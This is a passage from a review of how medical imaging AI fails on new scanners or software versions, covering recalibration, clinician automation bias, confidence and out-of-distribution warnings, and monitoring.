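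Even without such a link, removing traces of the familiar devices from a network's features may not help with a new device. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) separated the sources of error in methods that try to make features the same across data sources. On coloured handwritten digits, most methods achieved this only for the sources in the training data. On lymph-node slides from several hospitals, making the features more alike reduced their quality at unseen hospitals, presumably because the network had discarded detail useful for recognising cancer.

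### How these methods compare with plain training

Plain training pools the labelled images from all available devices and minimises the average loss. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the effectiveness of plain training a persistent puzzle. The paper cites a 2021 benchmark in which carefully tuned plain training did better on average than the best specialised methods, and a 2025 study that reached a similar result with further tuning. These benchmarks mostly use everyday pictures.

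Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) made the most extensive comparison for medical images in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, testing 30 methods on three tasks in 7,560 training runs. The tasks were to recognise dividing cells, tumours of four organs, and cancer in lymph nodes. Stain augmentation and starting from a network already trained on tissue images consistently did best. Both then used plain training on the labelled images. Macenko normalisation and adversarial training, also tested, did not match them.

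The comparison may overstate the value of starting from a network trained on tissue images. The network's training data consisted of 19 million image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that also supplied the slides for the four-organ task, so it may have included some of the test tissue. The lymph-node task gives the clearest evidence about equipment and staining, because every hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal images.

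By contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that two specialised methods clearly beat plain training on eye photographs from several sources. Both push the network to learn rules that work equally well on every source. The paper promotes an improved version of one of them, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. On the present evidence, a developer should start with plain training on varied images and adopt a more elaborate method only if it does better on images from devices not used in training.

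### Correcting the scores

A clinic that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it, but the supplier can adjust its output. Roschewitz and colleagues developed Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), which does this without any diagnoses. UPA replaces each score from the new device with the score at the same rank on a reference device:

s* = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

Here F_new(s) is the share of scores on the new device that are at or below s, and F_ref is the same function for the reference device. If 95% of the new device's scores are below 0.7 and 95% of the reference scores are below 0.4, UPA changes 0.7 to 0.4. The old threshold then applies. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

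The team trained a standard network on British mammograms and chose a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on a Hologic machine. They then measured the network's performance on three machines using Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

| Machine | Country | Youden's index before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
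| GE | United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

UPA largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three machines, although Youden's index rose on only one. The index can barely change even when the balance shifts, as the worked example near the start shows. On the original device, a threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84% and an index of 0.68. If a new device adds 0.3 to every score, specificity falls to 76% and sensitivity rises to 90%, but the index only drops to 0.66. If it adds 1.5, specificity falls to 31% and the index to 0.30. Youden's index is therefore a poor way to detect moderate shifts, which can still cause many extra recalls.

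About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for UPA to restore the balance. A screening programme can collect that many in days. However, the threshold in this test labelled about one healthy image in six as positive. If a programme recalls 5% of women, only about 13 of 250 examinations lie above the threshold, so the threshold's position depends more on chance and a larger sample would be sensible.

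At least one of the paper's authors was affiliated with Kheiron, the company whose AI needed new thresholds in Grampian. Kheiron had a commercial interest in automating that adjustment. The team published the network's scores, so others can check the calculations, but the screening mammograms are not public.

UPA assumes that the disease is about equally common on both devices. Suppose a clinic moves the classifier from the worked example, with its original threshold of 1.645, from screening to a referral department without changing the device. The prevalence rises from 0.8% to 14%, and the share of positive results rises from 5.5% to 13%. UPA corrects the higher scores as if the device had caused them and brings the share back to 5.5%, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to 2.41.

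| Per 10,000 patients, 1,400 with cancer | Without UPA | With UPA |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 894 | 478 |
| Cancers missed | 506 | 922 |
| False alarms | 430 | 69 |

The classifier was working normally, and the correction nearly doubled the number of missed cancers. A department with so many cancer cases would probably want a lower threshold than a screening programme. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) also found that decision rules tuned on development data do not transfer when prevalence changes.

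Small changes in prevalence do much less harm. If the prevalence in the example doubled to 1.6%, UPA would lower sensitivity only from 64% to 62%, so the assumption is reasonable for most screening programmes. In the mammography test, 2.5% of the reference images and about 1.8% of the others showed cancer.

*Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019) also works without diagnoses from the new setting, but it makes the opposite assumption, treating a change in the scores as a change in prevalence. If high scores become more common, it raises its estimate of how many patients are sick, whereas UPA lowers the scores. The full distribution of scores can hint at which assumption is right. In the worked example, a device that adds 0.5 to every score moves the median by 0.5, while the rise in prevalence to 14% moves it by only about 0.2. Real devices rarely add the same amount to every score, so this is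 weak evidence without some confirmed diagnoses.

Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores changed. They suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other causes. If the new prevalence is known, the clinic can choose reference cases with the same prevalence and still use UPA.

UPA also can't restore lost discrimination. One device in the worked example weakens the sign of cancer. Because so few women have cancer, UPA makes almost no correction on that device, and sensitivity rises only from 26% to about 27%.

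## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

None of these remedies prevents every device-dependent error, so clinicians may have to catch the rest. Even a radiologist who reads images from a new scanner well can be influenced by the AI's answer once it is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A device that raises an AI's scores could lead to the first kind of error, and one that lowers them could lead to the second.

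Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI output, but none of the experiments below produced the errors by changing the scanner. They therefore give only indirect evidence of how well clinicians would catch mistakes caused by a scanner change.

### Wrong categories for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

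| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct one about twice on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six times. The inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

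The table probably overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with right advice, and right advice may have made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the figures may not apply to products in use. Still, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad advice.

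### Biased predictions, with and without explanations

Developers often suggest that an AI should explain its answers so that clinicians can reject bad answers. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial of this idea, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

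The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, with 73% accuracy. They then saw six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from this 73%, in percentage points.

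| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps appeared to recover about two of the 11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so chance could explain the gain, but a moderate benefit remains possible. The team had meant the heatmaps to make the fault obvious. For example, one model predicted pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as thin bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and disregard such predictions.

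One model in the trial made an error close to a device-dependent one. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the model always predicted COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image-processing filter. A hospital's classifier could fail in a similar way if it had learned to use the appearance of images from the old X-ray software as a shortcut and the software then changed. However, the overall results combine this model with two others, which relied on age and body mass index, so they don't show whether clinicians noticed the filter's effect.

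All three biased models erred by predicting disease too often, and most of the lost accuracy was in specificity. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether clinicians would notice a disease the AI had missed. Its participants also weren't radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps easier to interpret.

A study of specialists also found little added benefit from heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. These averages cover all the scans, so they don't show whether heatmaps helped when the AI was wrong.

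### False marks from a real product

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists with real errors made by a commercial product, mdbrain. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. In 10 of the 20 examinations, it had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a normal artery. Nine radiologists read every examination with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they looked at its marks first.

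| Readers (three in each group) | False marks rated "certainly not an aneurysm", alone | Same, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these 30 findings with the software and nine without it. The very experienced readers' total did not change, unlike in the mammography experiment. Three readers are too few to show that the software's errors don't mislead specialists. A mark on an artery may also be easier to check than a category for a whole breast.

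The software also raised sensitivity across all readers from 88% to 97%, while specificity stayed at 79%. Inexperienced readers found all the aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but that difference could be due to chance. A clinic that switched off such a product to avoid automation bias would lose the gain in sensitivity.

The examinations came from four Siemens and Philips MRI scanners, with field strengths of 1.5 T and 3 T. Kim and colleagues did not report which scanner each false mark came from, so we can't tell whether the scanner contributed to any of them.

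### Errors visible in one case and errors visible only in aggregate

Whether a clinician can catch a device-dependent error depends partly on what it looks like in a single patient.

| Error | What the clinician sees | Can one case reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI maps layers of retina that don't exist | A map that contradicts the scan | Yes, if the software displays the map |
| The AI marks normal tissue | A mark to check against the anatomy | Often, but it may mislead a novice |
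| The AI's scores are slightly too high | An ordinary false alarm | No |
| The AI's scores are slightly too low | A missing flag, if disease is present | Only if the clinician finds the disease unaided |

The Moorfields segmentation error belongs in the first row, and the Grampian software upgrade in the third. A radiologist in Grampian could correctly dismiss every extra false alarm and still not realise that the upgrade had caused them, because the AI also raised false alarms before the upgrade.

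The worked example near the start shows how hard it is for clinicians to notice when the AI is wrong. In a session of 50 mammograms, the AI would flag about three on the original device and six or seven on the device that adds 0.5 to every score. But on the original device, it would flag six or more by chance in about one session in 18. Charts of the recall rate over many sessions can distinguish the effect of the device from chance.

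Scores that are too low are harder to notice because cancer is rare. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening examinations a year, 40 of them with cancer. On the device that subtracts 0.5, the AI would miss about eight more of these cancers than on the original. One cancer with a low score wouldn't reveal the problem, since the AI misses some on any device. To notice the difference, the radiologist would have to find the cancers without the AI's help and keep count for months.

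Too many false alarms can also make clinicians ignore the AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting an algorithm's information. In the worked example, adding 0.5 to the scores reduces the share of flagged women who have cancer from about 9% to 5%. A radiologist who learns to dismiss most flags may also dismiss some real cancers. A device that raises the AI's measured sensitivity could therefore fail to increase the number of cancers found.

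### Who looks first, and who looks at all

Looking at the AI's output first saves time. In the aneurysm study, the average reading took 136 seconds with the software and 179 without it. But some readers said that looking at the output first encouraged complacency, and many trusted that the company had tuned the product to miss very little. That trust could be misplaced if images from a different scanner lower the software's scores. Two radiologists also said that the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted it.

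Reading the image first gives the clinician an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and comparisons differ too much to attribute the smaller losses to reading the image first.

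Clinicians sometimes change their minds after seeing the AI's output because they trust the AI, rather than because of something in the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their mammogram readings. When they changed the category, they were about as likely to say they trusted the AI more than their own judgment as to cite a finding it had pointed out. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

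A wrong answer from the AI can also lead a reader to overlook disease. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment with older computer-aided detection software, in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. A clinic that records the reader's findings before showing the AI's result at least preserves the original reading.

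A triage system offers no such protection if nobody reads the images it labels negative. Suppose a clinic uses the classifier from the worked example for triage and lowers the threshold to 0.355 so that it flags 95% of cancers. Radiologists read only the flagged examinations. The table shows what happens if a new device lowers every score by 0.5.

| Per 10,000 women, 80 with cancer | Original device | New device |
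|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | about 3,660 | about 2,020 |
| Cancers among the unread examinations | 4 | 10 |

Staff would notice only a lighter workload. If a radiologist also read the negatives and caught 85% of the cancers among them, one or two of the ten would still be missed. This estimate is optimistic, because cancers that the AI misses may also be hard for people to see, and a negative AI result may influence the reader.

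### Displays that might help

An intermediate segmentation, such as the map of tissue and fluid from the Moorfields system, could be a better safeguard than a heatmap. A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence, but the clinician still has to work out whether that evidence supports the diagnosis. A segmentation labels the anatomy, and an eye specialist can compare those labels directly with the scan. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests segmentations could help, but De Fauw and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who saw a wrong map would reject the recommendation based on it. A segmentation also can't reveal a fault in a classifier that doesn't use it to calculate a score.

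Dratsch suggested showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The mammography experiment tested none of these measures. The AI's confidence may be an especially poor guide on a new device, since the blood-cell classifiers described earlier often gave wrong answers with high confidence on images from unfamiliar equipment.

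Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three lung and heart conditions. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For one group, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

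| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

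The method had an unusually good chance of working in this experiment because the team used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. In a clinic, software would have to choose using only the image and its own output.

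## Automatic warnings for a single image

The simplest warning uses only the header of the DICOM file, which can include the device's manufacturer, model, software version and settings. Software could compare these fields with a list of devices on which the classifier has been validated, and warn the reader about any image from another device. More elaborate warnings use the image itself, the classifier's output or the features inside the network.

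### Header and quality checks

A header check can detect changes only in the fields it compares. In Grampian, a check against a list of approved manufacturers or models would have passed every image after the upgrade, because only the software version changed. If the list had included the version, the check would have raised a warning on the first day. But a clinic that requires an exact match will also get warnings about harmless updates. The British audit of mammography systems found seven models with two to seven software versions each, so a national list would need at least 14 entries.

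The header can also reveal a new protocol on a familiar machine. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for programs that predict cancer survival from CT scans, separates familiar scans from unfamiliar ones by the slice thickness, pixel spacing, exposure time and tube current in their headers. A header check can't identify a failing detector or a processing setting that the file doesn't record.

Some header fields are also missing or wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) looked for the X-ray beam's direction in the series description in each file's header. Only 56.5% of 22,274 files had it there, and 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. The model and software version may be more reliable, since machines usually fill in those fields automatically, but a careful clinic would treat an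 image with either field blank as coming from an unlisted device.

That study mainly aimed to test AutoQC, a set of programs that check the images themselves. Selby and colleagues developed and tested it on chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries, with one image from each of 21,862 patients. Its quality score flagged only 34% of the poor images and about 3% of the good ones. Nearly all the poor images it missed had scratches or dead pixels. Without those images, the score flagged every poor image in the test, including blurred, low-contrast and excessively sharp ones.

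AutoQC might therefore notice a software update that sharpens images strongly. But the team built it to help developers clean large datasets and did not test it as a live warning. It took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card, so a clinic would probably need a version that uses less computing power.

A quality check also can't detect a device whose images are good but unfamiliar. The Spectralis scans that misled the Moorfields system were clear, and the Grampian mammography machines all met the national standards.

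### The classifier's confidence

Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's output into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the usual measure of confidence, and software can warn the reader when it is low. These warnings catch borderline cases, but on images from a new scanner the classifier can make more errors and trigger fewer warnings.

The worked example near the start illustrates this. Suppose the software marks a result as uncertain when its score is within 0.5 of the threshold, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5.

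| Per 10,000 women, 80 with cancer | Original device | Device that subtracts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Results marked uncertain | about 1,120 | about 490 |
| Cancers missed | 29 | 45 |
| Missed cancers marked uncertain | 13 | 16 |
| Missed cancers with no warning | 16 | 29 |

Most women are healthy and score below the threshold. When scores drop, theirs move further from it, so the classifier's confidence appears to rise for nearly everyone, including many of the women whose cancer it misses.

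Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on real changes in image source. A silent failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence. To measure this, they removed cases one at a time, starting with the least confident, and averaged the error rate among the remaining cases over all the steps. With plain softmax, this average was 15.3% on chest X-rays from collections used in training and 23.1% on X-rays from a collection not used in training. For microscope images of cells, it rose from 13.3% to 32.4% on new batches.

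The average rises both when the classifier makes more errors and when its confidence scores are worse at identifying them, so the increase does not show how much the scores deteriorated. The chest X-ray collections also came from different patients. Still, none of the more elaborate scores reliably prevented silent failures, and the best result on the unfamiliar chest X-rays was 22.1%. One method outperformed all the others on skin images from one hospital but did poorly on those from another.

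Elaborate confidence scores have a poor record even when the device stays the same. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets and found that no advanced method consistently beat plain softmax. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) also found plain softmax the best overall in a large comparison of image classifiers.

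### Calibration under dataset shift

A confidence figure is easier to act on if the classifier is well calibrated. The most common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs z by a constant T before the softmax step:

p = softmax(z/T)

The developer chooses T using images with known diagnoses. If there are two possible answers and the log-odds are 4, the classifier reports a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the log-odds become 2 and the probability falls to 88%, but the most likely answer stays the same.

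*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such corrections work on new data. The researchers trained 420 networks for eight tasks, four of them medical. In the mammography task, the networks learned to rate breast density from Selenia Dimensions images and were tested on images from five other machines and on a different type of image from the Selenia Dimensions. In the retinal task, networks trained on one collection graded diabetic retinopathy in two others, which differed from the first in cameras, patients and disease prevalence.

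Networks that started from a foundation model were better calibrated on the new data than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the team used. Averaging the outputs of three networks helped further. The best results came from combining the two and applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging.

The most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures to the images used for choosing T. The team added about one photograph for every ten medical images and labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on new devices, probably by raising T and so making the network less confident about everything. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In the main comparison, this trade-off appeared in five of the eight tasks, including the retinal one but not the mammography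 one. The photographs often did harm when the team averaged several networks.

Another method adjusts T for each image according to its distance from the training data. It improved calibration substantially on the mammography machines but made little difference in several other tasks and sometimes did harm on tissue slides. A developer would therefore have to test it on the intended task.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a warning better at finding errors. A classifier that reports 80% confidence for every image and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. With two possible answers, temperature scaling also doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so software that flags the least confident tenth would flag the same cases before and after scaling.

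### Disagreement among networks

A developer can train several copies of a network from different random starting values and warn the reader when their answers differ. Suppose five copies give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.32. If all five had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0. Agreement on 0.5 suggests that the image is ambiguous, while wide disagreement suggests that training did not determine the answer.

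Underspecification produces this kind of failure. De Fauw and colleagues saw such disagreement on Spectralis scans but did not test whether a warning based on it would have flagged the wrong referrals.

Disagreement between copies of a classifier doesn't reveal errors that all the copies share. If sharper images raise every copy's score by 0.5, the copies agree as closely as before. Copies trained at the same hospital may also learn the same shortcut.

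Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation, runs a single network several times with random parts switched off. In the experiment by Bungert and colleagues, it gave the 22.1% on unfamiliar chest X-rays, a small improvement on the 23.1% for plain softmax.

### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the automatic flagging of inputs that differ from the training data. A common method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Ordinary distance works badly for this because some features vary more than others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance D, which *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses on liver scans, takes both into account:

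D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new image and μ is their average over the training images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common in the training data. The superscript T means the list is written as a row, so the product is a single number.

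Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Images with features (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But D is about 2.1 for the first image and 8.9 for the second, because the two features usually rise and fall together. The method can therefore flag an image from a scanner that produces an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

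*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) explains that, for a classifier, the software usually calculates D separately for each diagnosis and keeps the smallest value. It flags the image if that value exceeds a threshold. The developer also has to choose which of the network's layers supplies the features, and Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best layer depends on what has changed. In one test, which did not involve a change of scanner, they trained networks on chest X-rays without medical devices and tried to detect X-rays that showed a pacemaker. The AUC was 0.57 with features from the last layer before the output, a common choice, and 0.75 with features from the best layer, which they could identify only because they already had the pacemaker images. Disagreement among three networks gave an AUC of 0.60.

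In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on medical images, including some from scanners absent from the training data. In the table, the AUC is the chance that the detector scores an unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one.

| Method | Tissue slides, other scanners | Brain MRI, another scanner or scan type |
|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 0.53 | 0.37 |
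| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The classifier's confidence was almost useless for recognising images from the unfamiliar slide scanners. For brain MRI it was worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar scans. The MRI column combines images from a Siemens scanner left out of training with a type of scan that has very different contrast, so the scanner may explain little of the high values there.

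With an AUC of 0.59, if the distances followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar slides would flag only about 9% of those from other scanners.

Using many layers worked far better, probably because the early layers respond to colours and edges, which scanners alter. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this method's results may be misleading, since it performed poorly when the cell type changed but the scanner and hospital did not. That sensitivity to equipment is an advantage in a warning about devices. But the test was easier than clinical use would be, because the team tuned the method on examples of unfamiliar images, some from other equipment.

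### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect device detector would miss most of a classifier's errors if most of them occurred on familiar devices. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases, 100 of them from a new device. The classifier is wrong for 5% of the cases from the old devices and 20% of those from the new one, which makes 45 + 20 = 65 errors. A perfect device detector flags all 100 cases from the new device. It catches 20 of the 65 errors and interrupts the reader unnecessarily for the 80 cases the classifier got right.

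The next table shows how the value of the same 100 flags depends on the classifier's error rate on the new device. The last row uses roughly the error rate from Moorfields.

| Error rate on the new device | Errors flagged | Errors not flagged | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| 20% | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| 47% | 47 | 45 | 53 |

Accurate image headers already identify the device almost perfectly. A detector that uses the network's features is worth adding only if it finds changes that the header doesn't record, and a weak one would add little. If it flagged 5% of the cases from the old devices and 9% from the new one, regardless of whether the classifier was right, it would flag 54 cases and catch about four of the 65 errors.

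Real devices vary in the same way as the rows of the table. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) compared one AI's results across the mammography machines in an American collection. The only significant difference it found was lower sensitivity on the Senographe Pristina, which supplied few images. Flagging every image from the other less common machines would have interrupted readers for little apparent benefit. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks outlined some unfamiliar scans well and failed on some familiar ones.

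In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best detector of unfamiliar images is also the best at preventing errors. Their main classifier identified whether a fetal ultrasound image showed the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained it on images from three GE scanner models. Its accuracy fell on a collection from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and fell further on an African collection from less advanced ones.

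The team also trained networks on the original images to recognise the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's body mass index. They calculated uncertainty from each kind of network with eight methods and repeated the training five times, for 160 networks in all. Uncertainty from the scanner-recognition networks detected images from the other two collections best.

The researchers then used each measure of uncertainty to decide when the main classifier should withhold its answer. In this test, the scanner-recognition networks generally did worse than networks trained on the anatomical task. A network that recognises scanners responds to texture and noise, which may not affect whether the main classifier can tell a brain from a thigh bone. The image collections also differed in their patients and operators, so the test did not isolate the effect of scanners. Still, it shows that a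 developer can improve the detection of unfamiliar images while making the warnings less useful to a clinician.

### The cost of refusing an image

A system can refuse to assess a doubtful image. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when one did. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

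Before the system arrived, nurses took the photographs and sent them to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. Results for eyes that looked normal typically took another one or two weeks, according to Beede and colleagues. The AI could give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

But its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and the extra visits were unnecessary.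 Nurses also spent time retaking or editing photographs.

The refusals probably prevented some wrong answers, but they shifted the burden to patients. Anyone who never made the second visit got no diagnosis, although an ophthalmologist might have been able to read the original photograph. The reported causes of the refusals were mainly lighting and haste, not an unfamiliar camera. Refusal could be even less productive with an unfamiliar camera, because a second photograph would come from the same camera.

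Alternatively, a specialist can read the image without the patient having to travel. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai study of 7,651 patients, the AI gave its result immediately and retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Checking every image takes much more of the specialists' time than checking only the doubtful ones. *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* describes a compromise at 35 centres in India, where the software sorted chest X-rays into normal, abnormal and "to be reviewed".

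### What a useful warning would tell the clinician to do

The right response to a warning depends on its cause. A message such as "unfamiliar image" doesn't give the cause, so the clinician has to work out whether to ignore the AI, repeat the scan or look for a fault.

| Reason for the warning | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|
| Device or software version not on the list | Read the image without the AI's result and report the change to whoever manages the AI |
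| Blurred or badly exposed image | Retake it while the patient is there, if that is safe; otherwise have a specialist read it |
| Score close to the threshold | Read the image with particular care or ask for a second reader |
| Features far from the training data, for no known reason | Check for the wrong body part or an artefact, then read the image without the AI's result |

After the Grampian upgrade, for example, the message could have been: "This machine now runs version 1.8. We have tested the AI only on version 1.7. Read this examination as usual, without the AI." Unlike an unfamiliarity score of 8.9, this gives the radiologist a reason and an instruction. If the clinic has measured the AI's error rate on the device, the message could include that too.

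Simulated images could give a first indication of the risk for a scanner without local results. In the mammography test by Stammel and colleagues, this method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 96% of classifier-scanner combinations. But it underestimated some of the losses, so a reassuring forecast would not justify removing the warning.

A clinic that replaces its only scanner would get the same device warning for every patient. It would do better to tell the staff once and switch off the AI for that scanner until someone has tested it there. When warnings are occasional, the software should state clearly that the AI has given no result, because clinicians may take a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient is healthy. Triage software also has to move the examination into the queue for human reading, because otherwise clinicians might never open the image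 and see the warning.

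## Monitoring a clinic's AI and controlling equipment changes

Some errors that no single image reveals show up when a department counts results over days or weeks. Three counts need no confirmed diagnoses:

- the distribution of the scores, for example their median and the share above a few chosen values
- the AI's recall rate
- disagreements between the AI and the human reader, with a separate count for each direction

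Cases that only the reader flagged are the most useful for detecting disease the AI misses, because some will turn out to be cancers that it scored too low.

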